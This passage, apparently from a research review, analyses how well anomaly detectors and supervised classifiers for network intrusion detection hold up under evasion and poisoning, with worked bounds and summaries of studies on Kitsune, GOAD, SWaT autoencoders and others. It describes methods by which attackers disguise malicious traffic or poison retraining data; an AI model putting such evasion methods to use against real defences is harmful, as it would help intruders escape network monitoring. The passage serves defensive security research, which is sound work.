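Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, showed that the shortage of data can be severe even for the simplest models. On data that a linear classifier can separate robustly, the standard maximum-margin method reaches an ordinary error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. But for any learning method, there is data of this kind on which the expected error under attack is at least proportional to k/n, where k is the number of features. Robust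 learning can need more examples as the number of features grows because it has to locate the boundary precisely in every direction. The dependence on k disappears if the gap between the classes is wider than robustness requires, and the error then falls with the square of the extra margin.

It is uncertain how well this applies to network traffic. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on how training data affects robustness and found that most ran experiments only on images.

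### A limit for classes that overlap

If some malicious inputs are within reach of benign ones, every detector will make errors under attack. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) and *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) work out how many of these errors are unavoidable using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

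Take one benign and one malicious input that are no more than 2ε apart. If an attacker can move each by ε, both can end up at the same midpoint. A detector gives that point a single verdict, so it gets at least one of the two wrong. Now pair off all the benign inputs with malicious ones, choosing the pairs so that as many as possible are within 2ε. Every such pair costs any detector at least one error. Let D(ε) be the share of pairs that remain more than 2ε apart under the best pairing:

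D(ε) = min over all pairings of P[dist(x, z) > 2ε]

If benign and malicious inputs are equally common, the lowest error rate that any detector can achieve is

R*(ε) = ½ [1 − D(ε)]

Suppose there are four benign and four malicious flows, and the best pairing puts three of the four pairs within 2ε. Then D = ¼ and R* = ⅜, which is three errors in eight flows. By the theorem, some detector achieves this error rate, so the limit is exact. The limit depends only on the two distributions and the budget, so it applies however the detector was trained.

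If the attacker can perturb only malicious samples, the same argument applies with ε in place of 2ε, because the attacker can make a malicious sample identical to a benign one only when the two are within ε of each other.

Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the limit for pairs of image classes, using 2,000 training images from each class. The gap between this limit and the error of adversarially trained networks widened as the attacker's budget grew, so the networks were failing on images that a better classifier could have got right.

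### A worked example with 50 features

Suppose a flow has 50 independent features, each normally distributed in benign traffic with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Attacks differ only in the mean of feature 1, which is d. Let d be 4 at first, so that attacks are on average four standard deviations above the benign mean in that feature.

The classes overlap, since a normal distribution has no end. For this model, Pydi and Jog's result gives

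R*(ε) = Q(d/2 − ε) for ε < d/2, and ½ for larger ε

where Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t, and ε is the Euclidean length of the change. At d = 4, the best possible error is 2.3% without an attacker, 15.9% at ε = 1 and 50% at ε = 2, when detection is no better than guessing. If only the attacks move, the last two figures are 6.7% and 15.9%.

These rates weigh false alerts and missed attacks equally. An operator is more likely to fix the false-positive rate, so consider a supervised classifier that has learned the right feature and flags a flow when x₁ is above a threshold. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33. Since x₁ is normally distributed around d in attacks, the detection rate is

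D = Φ(d − 2.33)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For d = 4 this is Φ(1.67), or 95%. The attacker's best move is to lower x₁, which has the same effect as lowering d. A change of length 1 leaves Φ(0.67), or 75%, and a change of length 2 leaves Φ(−0.33), or 37%.

No other detector can guarantee more. If an attacker shifts every attack by ε towards the benign mean, the attacks are centred on d − ε. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test between two known distributions at a fixed false-positive rate puts a threshold on the ratio of their densities, which here amounts to a threshold on x₁. So 75% and 37% are upper limits for both supervised classifiers and anomaly detectors.

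A natural anomaly detector for the same traffic doesn't know which feature attacks will change, so it measures the distance from the benign mean in all of them:

s(x) = x₁² + x₂² + … + x₅₀²

This score ranks flows in the same order as a Gaussian mixture with a single component. On benign flows it follows a chi-squared distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 10, and a 99th percentile of 76.2, which is the threshold. Attacks raise the mean score by d² = 16, to 66, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The average attack therefore scores about 10 points below the threshold, and only about 21% of attacks exceed it.

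| Detector at a 1% false-positive rate | Unaltered attacks | Best change of length 1 | Best change of length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear test on feature 1 | 95% | 75% | 37% |
| Sum of squares over 50 features | 21% | 2% | 0.06% |

The starting detection rate is low because the attack looks normal in 49 of the features. Random variation in those features is unrelated to the attack, but it raises the threshold. With the same shift of 4, a sum of squares over feature 1 alone would detect 92% of attacks, and a sum over ten features would detect 58%.

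The steep fall under attack occurs because almost all attacks lie close to the acceptance region, a ball of radius √76.2 = 8.73. The shortest way in is straight towards the centre, so a change of length 2 can bring in every attack within 10.73 of the centre, that is, those with an original score of 115 or less. Only about six attacks in 10,000 score higher.

This best change spreads over all 50 features, but real attackers can rarely control all of them. If the attacker can lower only feature 1, a change of 2 still cuts the detection rate to about 3%. If the attack works only when feature 1 stays as it is, the linear test still detects 95%, because it uses only that feature. But the attacker can make the other 49 features unusually close to average, and a change of length 2 in those features cuts the detection rate of the sum-of-squares test to below 1%.

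In the earlier two-feature example, the circle of radius 3 excluded every attack with x₁ = 4. With 50 features the radius is 8.73, so such an attack can easily fall inside the ball.

### An attack in a different feature

The comparison reverses when the attack is new. If the attack shifts feature 2 instead of feature 1, x₁ keeps its benign distribution, so the linear test flags 1% of the attacks, the same as its false-positive rate. The sum of squares weights all features equally, so its detection rate does not change.

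| Attack | Linear test on feature 1 | Sum of squares over 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 4 in feature 1 | 95% | 21% |
| Shift of 4 in feature 2 | 1% | 21% |
| Shift of 8 in feature 2 | 1% | 99% |

When attacks are shifted by 8, the sum of squares still detects about 46% of them after the attacker's best change of length 2. So anomaly detection works in this model when attacks are far enough from benign traffic in any direction. The linear test works at smaller distances but requires knowing the direction.

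A real classifier also has to learn the direction from data. Suppose it sees only ten attacks and uses their average as its weights, with the benign mean known to be zero. The weight on feature 1 will be close to 4. The other 49 weights should be zero, but chance will make them about 0.3 in size. The classifier still detects roughly 88% of unaltered attacks, compared with 95% for the ideal test on feature 1. If the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5, the ideal test still detects 88%, but the learned classifier detects only about 27%, because changing each of the other 49 features also lowers its score a little. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe this difficulty of robust learning with many features.

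### Attacks inside the benign range

An anomaly detector can reliably separate attacks from benign traffic only if the attacks lie beyond the most unusual benign traffic, so a difference between the classes is not enough. Suppose that x₁ is between 1.95 and 2.05 in every attack. About 4.6% of benign flows are at least 2 from the mean in that feature, so an anomaly detector that flags the most extreme 1% will miss every attack. A supervised classifier can flag only the flows in that narrow band, which would catch every attack while flagging 0.5% of benign flows.

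That perfect detection rate is fragile, however, because an attacker can move an attack out of the band by changing x₁ by at most 0.1. Labels let the classifier detect attacks in the middle of benign traffic, but the attacks remain just as close to that traffic. A near-perfect score on unaltered attacks is therefore weak evidence that they are well separated from benign traffic.

### Why AUROC and detection at a fixed threshold diverge

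In the 50-feature model with d = 4, the sum of squares has a fairly high AUROC of about 0.84, even though it misses 79% of attacks. The linear test has an AUROC of Φ(d/√2). When the attacker shifts attacks by 2, this AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.92, while the detection rate falls from 95% to 37%.

The reason is that AUROC averages the detection rate over every possible false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. The range below 1% contributes at most a hundredth of the total. Let α be the false-positive rate in use and D the detection rate there. Below α the detection rate is at most D, and above α it is at most 1, so

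AUROC ≤ αD + (1 − α) = 1 − α(1 − D)

which can be rearranged as

D ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/α

At a false positive rate of α = 1%, an AUROC of 0.995 guarantees a detection rate of at least 50%, but the detection rate can be zero if the AUROC is 0.99 or lower.

In the worst case, a detector with a high AUROC flags no attacks at a low false positive rate. Suppose 98% of benign flows score below 10, the remaining 2% are large nightly backups that score above 20, and every attack scores 15. An attack outranks a random benign flow 98% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.98. But keeping false positives at 1% requires a threshold above 20, so the detector misses every attack. Zaro attributes the low detection rates of the isolation forest and the autoencoder to this kind of long tail in the benign scores.

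A long tail harms an anomaly detector more than a supervised classifier that has learned what backups look like. The classifier can give backups low scores, which lowers its threshold. The anomaly detector has no attacks to compare backups with, so it can only treat them as rare.

### Measuring separation on real traffic

Xiong and colleagues note that there is no standard measure of separation for actual datasets. Many candidates exist, however. *A Multi-Criteria Complexity Evaluation of Cyberattack Detection Datasets in Industrial Control Systems* applies twelve classifier-independent measures of how hard the classes are to tell apart. Three approaches are especially relevant to evasion.

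The distance to the nearest input of the other class follows directly from the definition of separation, and Yang and colleagues used it for images. Its minimum over a dataset is very sensitive to errors. In one of their datasets, a duplicated image with conflicting labels would have made the separation zero, so they set aside three examples out of 73,257. Intrusion data has the same problem. Before testing, Zaro removed duplicate flows and all flows whose features appeared under more than one label, 384,774 of about 2.1 million in total. A minimum distance calculated after such cleaning leaves out the flows that no detector could tell apart. The share of malicious flows that have a benign flow within ε is more informative.

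A finite sample can also make the classes look much further apart than they are. In a sample of 10,000 benign flows and 10,000 attacks from the 50-feature model with d = 4, random variation across the 50 dimensions keeps almost all flows far apart. Two benign flows are typically about 10 apart, and a benign flow and an attack about 10.8. The closest pair from different classes will almost certainly be more than 4 apart. If that distance were the true separation, a detector could make no errors at ε = 2. However, the transport limit for the same model at ε = 2 is an error rate of 50%.

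The pairing calculation has the same weakness when it uses a sample, and would give a limit of zero here. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measuring separation in a dataset does not establish the separation of the underlying distribution. Sparse data can also make classes look less separable than they are. *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* describes datasets of two or three points in which the nearest neighbour almost always belongs to the wrong class, although a straight line divides the classes.

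Related measures use averages instead of the minimum distance. *problexity* (2022), a software library for assessing classification problems, compares each input's distance to its nearest neighbour of the same class with its distance to the nearest neighbour of the other class. It also calculates how often an input's nearest neighbour belongs to the other class. *Attack vs Benign Network Intrusion Traffic Classification* (Andrecut, 2022) found that labelling each flow by its nearest neighbour worked about as well as complex models on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a widely used intrusion dataset. This suggests that most flows in the dataset lie closest to others of their own class, but it does not show how far they are from the other class, which is the distance to compare with an attacker's budget.

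**A linear test** fits a linear classifier, then expresses the gap between the average benign and malicious outputs in standard deviations. On the 50-feature model, with enough data, it recovers d = 4 and is unaffected by the noise that distorts nearest-neighbour distances. However, it detects only separation that a flat boundary can capture. *A Novel Intrinsic Measure of Data Separability* (2021) tested measures of this type on a dataset in which each class occupies two diagonally opposite corners of a square. On these measures, it scored as harder than a dataset with random labels, even though its classes have much clearer boundaries. A poor linear result is therefore weak evidence that the classes overlap.

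One can measure the **overlap of the scores** by running a trained detector on both classes and counting the malicious inputs that score below the threshold, or below the threshold plus some margin. This measure is the closest to what an operator needs, but it depends on the detector as well as the data. The sum of squares gives heavily overlapping scores on the same flows that the linear test separates almost cleanly, so a large overlap may mean only that the detector is using the wrong features. A small overlap doesn't establish robustness, because a steep score can change completely over a short distance, as the narrow band around x₁ = 2 shows.

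All three approaches describe only the dataset they are applied to. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) documents design faults in seven popular benchmarks. Such faults can create a separation between benign and malicious traffic that does not exist in real networks.

### How scaling changes the answer

The measured separation between benign and malicious traffic depends on how the researcher scales the features. Suppose a benign flow carries 1,000 bytes and a malicious one 10,000. If a few huge transfers give byte counts a standard deviation of one million, the two flows are 0.009 apart after standardising. If the researcher takes natural logarithms first, and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 2, they are 1.15 apart. If more varied background traffic raises that standard deviation to 3, the same two flows are 0.77 apart.

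The budget changes meaning in the same way. On Zaro's scale, a change of ε multiplies a feature's value plus one by exp(εσ), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of that sum. At ε = 0.2, the factor is about 1.5 for σ = 2 and 1.8 for σ = 3. It ranged from 1.4 to 2.8 across the middle half of Zaro's attacker-controllable features. Two studies that report robustness at ε = 0.2 may therefore have allowed attackers to make quite different changes to traffic. Their ratios of separation to budget can be compared once the separation and the budget are both converted back into changes that an attacker would have to make to real traffic.

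Scaling affects some detectors as well as the measurements. Stretching a feature does not change which flows a decision tree can divide, because the tree's thresholds stretch with it. Most anomaly detectors add up differences across features, so stretching a feature gives it more weight. In the 50-feature model, multiplying feature 1 by 3 before summing the squares raises the detection rate from 21% to about 90% for attacks with a shift of 4 in that feature, but lowers it from 21% to about 3% for attacks with the same shift in feature 2. Choosing the scaling that works best on known attacks therefore gives an anomaly detector some of the information a classifier gets from labels, but also some of the classifier's weakness against attacks that look different.

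## How have anomaly detectors held up under attack?

In the 50-feature model, the anomaly detector caught few attacks and missed most of those after a small change. Tests on recorded traffic show a similar but milder pattern, though several of the best-known tests measure something other than evasion.

### Kitsune's autoencoders

Much of the early work concerns Kitsune, an anomaly detector light enough to run on a simple router. Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) tested it on a network of surveillance cameras and on a Wi-Fi network of nine connected devices and three PCs.

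For every packet, Kitsune calculates more than 100 statistics about the packet and the recent traffic on its channel. It divides these statistics into groups and passes each group to a small autoencoder, then measures the root-mean-square error of the reconstruction. A final autoencoder takes these errors as input, and its own reconstruction error is the anomaly score. The score is therefore high when the combination of errors is unusual for benign traffic. Kitsune flags a packet when the score reaches βφ, where φ is the highest score recorded during training and β is a constant of at least 1.

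In *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019) attacked these autoencoders with full knowledge of the model. They used recorded traffic from Mirai, malware that takes over cameras and similar devices, and edited the 100 normalised features directly. They allowed any feature to change by any amount and did not check whether real traffic could produce the result.

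Clements and colleagues' main finding is that changing an average of 1.38 features is enough to fool the detector. A 2020 survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, describes the test as an "integrity" attack, the term for malicious traffic that evades detection. But Clements and colleagues state that these runs started from 1,000 random benign inputs. The detector already accepts nearly all benign inputs, so the only mistake left to cause is a false alert. The size of the changes also suggests that the attack caused false alerts. The method that changed the fewest features moved a feature by about 4.5 times its range in training, which should make almost any packet look anomalous.

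Clements and colleagues label a second set of runs as attempts to cause false alerts, but these runs seem to have started from malicious inputs. They say the attacks were difficult partly because many malicious inputs lie far outside the normal range. If the runs did start from malicious inputs, they are the real test of evasion, and their results are quite different from those of the first set.

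| Method | Success from benign inputs | Features changed | Success from (apparently) malicious inputs | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 100% | 100 | 4% | 100 |
| Saliency map, which changes one influential feature at a time | 100% | 2.3 | 0% | – |
| Carlini and Wagner's optimisation | 100% | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Elastic net, a variant that favours few changes | 100% | 1.2 | 100% | 8.7 |

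The two simpler attack methods almost always failed, while the two stronger ones always succeeded. The elastic net attack changed about nine features per input, and the largest change averaged 3.6 times the feature's range in training. The researchers chose the 1,000 inputs whose scores were closest to the threshold, which made evasion easier. An attacker with full knowledge could apparently evade Kitsune's autoencoders every time, but only by changing features by large amounts. The paper doesn't report the detection rate for the Mirai traffic as a whole before and after the attack.

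### Three detectors on the same recordings

Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2019), in *Towards Evaluation of NIDSs in Adversarial Setting*, measured detection before and after the attack. They used CIC-IDS2017, five days of traffic that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded on a controlled network, to test Kitsune and two detectors that score whole flows. Zaro later used a corrected release of the same recordings.

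The first flow detector, DAGMM (deep autoencoding Gaussian mixture model), trains an autoencoder and a Gaussian mixture together. It appends the reconstruction error to the autoencoder's code for a flow, giving a short vector z, and scores the flow as −log p(z), where p is the mixture's density. Bouman and Heskes found that plain autoencoders can accurately reconstruct some flows far from the benign data. Such flows will usually still have an unusual code, however.

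The second flow detector uses a BiGAN, a type of generative adversarial network with three parts. The generator learns to turn random codes into artificial flows, and the encoder learns to turn real flows into codes. The discriminator learns to distinguish the real pairs of flow and code from the artificial ones. After training on benign traffic, the detector encodes a new flow, rebuilds it with the generator, and combines the reconstruction error with the discriminator's output.

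Hashemi and colleagues trained all three on Monday's traffic, which is entirely benign and contains 11.7 million packets in 529,481 flows. They tested on the rest of the week but left out attacks on web applications, because the features came only from packet headers, which reveal little about such attacks.

The attacker had an exact copy of the detector but worked from outside the network and used no more machines or addresses than the original attack. Against Kitsune, the attacker could change the timing and size of its own packets and add extra ones. This was a traffic-space attack, so Kitsune's features were computed from the altered packets. Against the two flow detectors, the researchers used the gradient to change feature values. They left features that depended on the victim's replies unchanged and recalculated those that follow directly from others, such as averages. Some of the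 resulting flows may still be impossible, so Hashemi and colleagues call these results a lower bound on robustness.

| Detector | Average detection rate, unaltered | After the attack | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune (with a Gaussian mixture) | 43.6% | 16.6% | 38% |
| DAGMM | 60.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| BiGAN | 49.3% | 35.7% | 72% |

The thresholds behind these detection rates allowed a false-positive rate of 10%, which makes the results worse than they look. On the invented network with one million flows a day, a flow detector would raise about 100,000 false alerts. Flagging 10% of traffic at random would also catch about 10% of the attacks, so Kitsune's 16.6% is not far above chance. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Zaro's anomaly detectors had much lower detection rates, even on unaltered attacks.

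The share retained varies considerably between detectors, but the table is weak evidence that a BiGAN is inherently more robust than Kitsune, because Kitsune faced a different attack and scores packets, while the others score flows. The averages may also depend on very little data. The test set has only 11 flows from Heartbleed, an attack on a flaw in encryption software, and 36 from infiltration, compared with 230,124 from the largest denial-of-service attack.

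Kitsune's detection rate fell most when Heartbleed was disguised, by up to 70%, and the flow detectors' fell most for disguised port scans, by up to 68%. A port scan probes many ports on a machine to see which respond, and the attacker can choose its pace and much of the form of its packets. This may explain the drop for port scans, although Hashemi and colleagues do not test whether it does.

Hashemi and colleagues altered traffic, but they tested it on a version of Kitsune that used a Gaussian mixture instead of the original ensemble of autoencoders, because the mixture detected more attacks. The other 2019 study attacked the autoencoders without altering traffic. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) tested the autoencoders and several supervised models with altered traffic. It found that earlier attacks, designed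 against signature-based systems and older anomaly detectors, had almost no effect on the newer detectors. Like the MagNet results, this suggests that an attack is a poor test of robustness unless it suits its target.

### A detector built on random transformations

Hashemi and colleagues observed that all three of their detectors are deterministic, so any input that fools the attacker's copy also fools the real one. They proposed making detectors partly random. In *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, Bergman and Hoshen (2020) reported a much more favourable result for GOAD, their detector of roughly this kind.

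GOAD applies M random transformations to each input. Each one multiplies the input by a random matrix and may add a constant:

T(x, m) = Wₘx + bₘ

A neural network f then maps the transformed inputs to new points. Training on normal data pulls the points from each transformation m towards their own centre cₘ and pushes them away from the other centres. For a new input, GOAD works out how confidently the network can tell which transformation produced each point:

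P(m | x) = [exp(−‖f(T(x, m)) − cₘ‖²) + λ] / [Σₖ exp(−‖f(T(x, m)) − cₖ‖²) + Mλ]

s(x) = −Σₘ log P(m | x)

where λ is a small constant. The network has learned to recognise the transformations only on normal data, so it should recognise them less well on anomalies. With 64 transformations, an input for which every probability is 0.99 scores about 0.6. An input that lands far from every centre has a probability of 1/64 each time and scores about 266.

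The random matrices work somewhat like a secret key, because an attacker who knows the design and the training data, but not the matrices, has to build a substitute with different ones. Bergman and Hoshen trained three networks to measure the benefit. Networks A and B shared transformations but started from different random weights, and network C had its own transformations. They used PGD against A to make anomalies look normal, then tested all three networks on the altered inputs. On KDD, the 1999 intrusion benchmark behind NSL-KDD, accuracy at recognising the transformations on anomalies rose by 3.7% for A, 1.3% for B and 0.2% for C. The rise for A on CIFAR-10 images was 12.8%.

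These changes are small, and the fall from A to C supports the idea that hidden random choices make attacks transfer less well. The evidence for general robustness is much weaker. Bergman and Hoshen measured how well the networks recognised transformations, which affects the anomaly score, but did not report how many altered attacks went undetected. They also gave no perturbation budget, so readers cannot tell whether PGD failed because the detector was robust or because the permitted changes were tiny.

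The PGD result may also overstate the detector's robustness, because the score is nearly flat far from every centre. There, the exponential terms in the formula almost vanish and each probability stays close to 1/M whatever the attacker does, so the gradient gives PGD little or no direction to follow. A query-based search, or a transferred attack that started from a better position, might still succeed. Bergman and Hoshen did not try these, or an attack that averages over many random sets of transformations to find changes that work against most of them.

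The choice of data is another problem. About 80% of the records in this version of KDD are attacks, and Bergman and Hoshen followed an earlier convention in treating attacks as the normal class and benign traffic as the anomaly. They also used a reversed version, KDD-Rev, with attacks as the anomaly, but they give the robustness figures for KDD. If those figures come from the first arrangement, as the name implies, they were trying to disguise benign traffic as attacks. GOAD's resistance to attacks disguised as benign traffic is therefore still largely untested.

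### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2025) tests six "anomaly detection systems" for industrial equipment against transferred attacks. By the definitions used here, all six are supervised classifiers, so the study doesn't show how anomaly detectors hold up under attack. Four are tree-based models and two are neural networks, all trained on records labelled normal or anomalous. The data are also not network traffic. One dataset describes charging sessions for electric vehicles, with anomalies made by randomly altering 20% of the records, and the other holds sensor readings from a model clean room.

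The attacker did not know the target model but had its training and test data, and used them to train a substitute neural network. The attacker could change only continuous features, and only within valid ranges. At a perturbation budget of 0.31, PGD lowered the random forest's detection rate from 91.0% to 68.2% on the charging data and from 95.5% to 84.3% on the sensor data. The detection rate of one of the neural networks hardly changed on the sensor data, but it was only 47.8% before the attack.

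Meskini and colleagues added two models that learn without examples of altered inputs, an isolation forest and a reconstruction-based adversarial network, as separate detectors to flag adversarial examples as unusual. Both performed poorly. The altered records evidently did not stand out much from ordinary ones, which suggests that anomaly detection may not catch evasion automatically. However, both detectors had trained on normal and anomalous records together, so they were not modelling benign data alone.

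Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, worked with an anomaly detector, an autoencoder trained on benign traffic from smart televisions, cameras, speakers and similar devices. It turns 235 consecutive packets into a square black-and-white image, with one row per packet and one column for each bit of the header and timing fields. It flags an image if the reconstruction error exceeds the 95th percentile of errors on the benign training data. Both the detector and the attack came from PANDA, an earlier framework by Swain and colleagues, who had reported that the attack reliably evaded this autoencoder and transferred to other detectors.

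The attacker in PANDA knows the type of model and the features but not the exact weights, and may change only the time between packets. In memory, the altered traffic images clearly shifted the reconstruction error. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered traffic as packets and read it back, the error returned almost to the level of the original malicious traffic. Packet times must be whole microseconds and move forward, and rounding undid much of the calculated change. The attack also changed pixel values by up to 0.5, but a bit in a real packet can only be 0 or 1.

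The paper does not state what share of attacks the autoencoder caught before and after, so its results cannot be compared with Hashemi and colleagues' figures. It is still a useful warning about feature-space results, because researchers had chosen the representation for its ability to convert back into packets, yet the conversion did not preserve the evasion.

Bunzel and Siwakoti also found that the in-memory attacks concentrated the reconstruction error in the timing columns. A check for this pattern flagged 99.7% of the altered windows, with two false positives among 39,058 unaltered ones. On one smart bulb, however, it caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service probes. The attacker in these tests did not know about the check, and the researchers expect that an attacker who did could weaken it.

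### Attack traffic in the training data

An attacker does not need to alter an attack that the detector has already learned as normal, either because someone poisoned the training data or because attack traffic got into the benign recordings by accident.

Contamination can do harm even if it doesn't affect the model, because defenders use the same kind of traffic to set the threshold. Suppose a defender holds out 20,000 supposedly benign flows, of which 1,000 are really attacks, and sets the threshold so that 1% of the flows, or 200, score above it. Even a detector that scores every attack above every benign flow would then flag only 200 of the 1,000 attacks. Kitsune's threshold is more vulnerable because it depends on the highest training score, so one anomalous malicious packet during training could raise it for all later traffic.

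To measure how contamination affects the models, Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, trained six deep detectors on benign traffic mixed with 0%, 5%, 8% or 12% unaltered attack records. They repeated each test 20 times. The table gives the F1 score, which is high only when the detection rate and the share of alerts that are genuine are both high. The newer dataset is CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

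| Detector | What the score measures | KDD, clean | KDD, 12% | 2018 data, clean | 2018 data, 5% | 2018 data, 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 93.8 | 69.9 | 60.2 | 42.2 | 23.4 |
| DAGMM | Improbability of the code and error | 93.8 | 40.7 | 41.7 | 30.4 | 15.9 |
| ALAD, a successor to BiGAN | Reconstruction error inside a discriminator | 94.7 | 82.6 | 49.5 | 39.8 | 35.0 |
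| NeuTraLAD | Failure to match learned transformations of the input | 93.7 | 81.7 | 61.7 | 49.1 | 24.8 |
| DSEBM | A learned "energy", low for normal data | 96.7 | 92.5 | 32.9 | 32.5 | 31.8 |
| DUAD | Reconstruction error, after filtering the training data | 96.8 | 91.3 | 57.3 | 52.7 | 43.3 |

Every detector got worse, but by very different amounts. DAGMM's performance fell the most on KDD because it fits a density to all its training data, including any attacks. Those attacks shift the mixture towards themselves, and Nkashama and colleagues add that this can leave normal traffic in regions of low density. DUAD's performance fell less because it repeatedly sorts its training data into clusters and keeps only the compact ones, which removes some of the attacks. DSEBM barely changed on the 2018 data, but it was already the weakest of the six on clean data. Zaro's autoencoder similarly retained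 a large share of its detections, but it had very few to begin with.

The difference between the two datasets also fits the argument about separation. In a two-dimensional projection of KDD, the attacks lie mostly apart from normal traffic, and DUAD could filter many of them out. In the 2018 data, the infiltration attacks overlap heavily with normal traffic, and filtering worked less well. A projection shows distances between flows only roughly, but the scores are consistent with it. Nkashama and colleagues also tried an autoencoder with an added penalty that pulls the codes towards a learned centre. At 12% contamination, its F1 score was 93.3 on KDD, hardly lower than on clean data, but on the 2018 data it fell from 63.0 to 42.0.

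Contamination of 12% is high, and a careful defender would probably keep it lower. But the test was lenient about thresholds. Nkashama and colleagues used labelled examples to set each one at the value that gave the best F1 score, so none of the losses come from the threshold problem described above. An operator without labels would face that problem as well as contamination.

Bergman and Hoshen likewise added anomalies to GOAD's training data, and found that GOAD degraded more slowly than DAGMM at every contamination level they tried on KDD. Attacks were again the normal class in this test, so the contamination was benign traffic.

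### Retraining on an attacker's readings

Besides stray attack records, a detector may receive misleading data that an attacker feeds it deliberately. Operators create an opportunity for this when they retrain the detector regularly to keep up with gradual changes in the system. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied this attack on data from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore built for research. Their detector was an autoencoder that reads sensor values and the states of pumps and valves, so it monitors the physical process rather than network traffic.

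The attacker in this study controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector. The sensor's false readings go to the detector and to the controller that runs the plant. An attacker might want to report a low water level in a full tank, for example, so that the controller lets it overflow. A sudden false reading would raise an alert, and the operator retrains the detector only on data that raised no alert. The attacker therefore tries to shift the detector's model of normal readings towards the planned attack over repeated retraining.

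None of the ten relevant attacks in the SWaT data could be hidden at full strength. Weaker versions of four could be, but adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of these, and halving the threshold stopped the fourth. On artificial signals, even moderate attacks sometimes needed more false data than there was genuine training data. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that detectors of this kind are hard to manipulate, perhaps because physical laws tie the sensors' values together.

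Ten months later they largely reversed this finding. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) simulated seven of the same attacks on benign recordings from the plant. When the autoencoder examined only two readings at a time, all seven succeeded after 1 to 11 rounds of false data. The extra sensors had blocked two of these attacks in the first study, and the detector was again modelling those sensors. The later study produced the attacks, scaled the data and retrained the model differently, so it is hard to say which change mattered most. The earlier result evidently depended on details of the set-up and does not establish a general property of autoencoders.

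In the second study, attacks that changed a reading slowly were the easiest to hide at the usual threshold. They needed only one or two rounds because the detector's error on them was low from the start. When the researchers halved the threshold and had the detector examine 30 readings at a time, they could no longer hide one of these slow attacks within the 300 steps they allowed. They could still hide most of the other attacks, although this generally took more rounds, in one case 39.

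Lower thresholds and longer windows therefore help, and they do fairly little harm to ordinary detection on this data. Lengthening the window from a single reading to 30 reduced the average F1 score from 0.846 to 0.828, and the threshold could fall to a quarter of its usual value without causing false positives. Running a short-window and a long-window detector side by side helped more. On artificial signals, the largest attack tested against the pair took 62 rounds of false data, compared with 8 and 5 for the two detectors separately. These measures delay attackers rather than stop them, since Kravchik and colleagues found that on these signals an attacker with no time limit could get almost any attack accepted.

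## What happens when both kinds are tested on the same data?

Most of the tests in the last section attacked only an anomaly detector. Hashemi and colleagues, for example, did not test a supervised classifier against the attack they used on Kitsune, so we can't tell from their results whether training on labels would have helped. Few researchers have tested both kinds of detector on the same data, and several of those who did left the attacks unaltered. Zaro's study altered the attacks and set every detector to the same false-positive rate, which makes it the most direct comparison so far.

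### How Zaro set up the comparison

Examples of new attacks are scarce by definition, so researchers sometimes alter known attacks and use the results as stand-ins. Zaro originally planned to build a test set this way and held a few attack families out of training solely to check that altered attacks behaved like new ones. The altered attacks behaved differently, and that difference became the subject of the paper.

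The data came from a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, whose original version contains errors in its flows and labels. Zaro used six attack families: denial of service from one machine (DoS), denial of service from many machines (DDoS), port scans, password guessing, botnet traffic and attacks on web applications. Each test set held 5,000 DoS, 5,000 DDoS, 2,309 port-scan and 2,080 password-guessing flows, but only 221 botnet and 32 web-attack flows.

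The four supervised classifiers were a random forest, XGBoost, a small convolutional network (1D-CNN) and an FT-Transformer, which adapts the neural network design used in language models to tables of features. They trained on 80,000 benign flows and up to 15,000 flows from each attack family. The isolation forest and the autoencoder trained only on the benign flows. Zaro set every threshold for a 1% false-positive rate and repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which changed the sampled flows and the models' starting points. The figures below are averages over those runs.

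Each of the four classifiers flagged at least 99.9% of unaltered attacks from families in its training data. Zaro treats this as a ceiling, not an estimate of performance in the field. The split between training and test data was random, so nearly identical flows from one attack session could appear in both.

### Detection of altered attacks

The attacker ran a query-based search against all six detectors at ε = 0.5. It could change only the 42 attacker-controllable features, but it saw the exact score of every flow it submitted and had no limit on queries.

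| Detector | Training data | Unaltered attacks flagged | Altered attacks flagged | Share of detections retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Labelled | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| XGBoost | Labelled | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| FT-Transformer | Labelled | 99.9% | 66.7% | 67% |
| 1D-CNN | Labelled | 99.9% | 18.7% | 19% |
| Autoencoder | Benign only | 4.6% | 2.9% | about 63% |
| Isolation forest | Benign only | 10.5% | 0.5% | about 5% |

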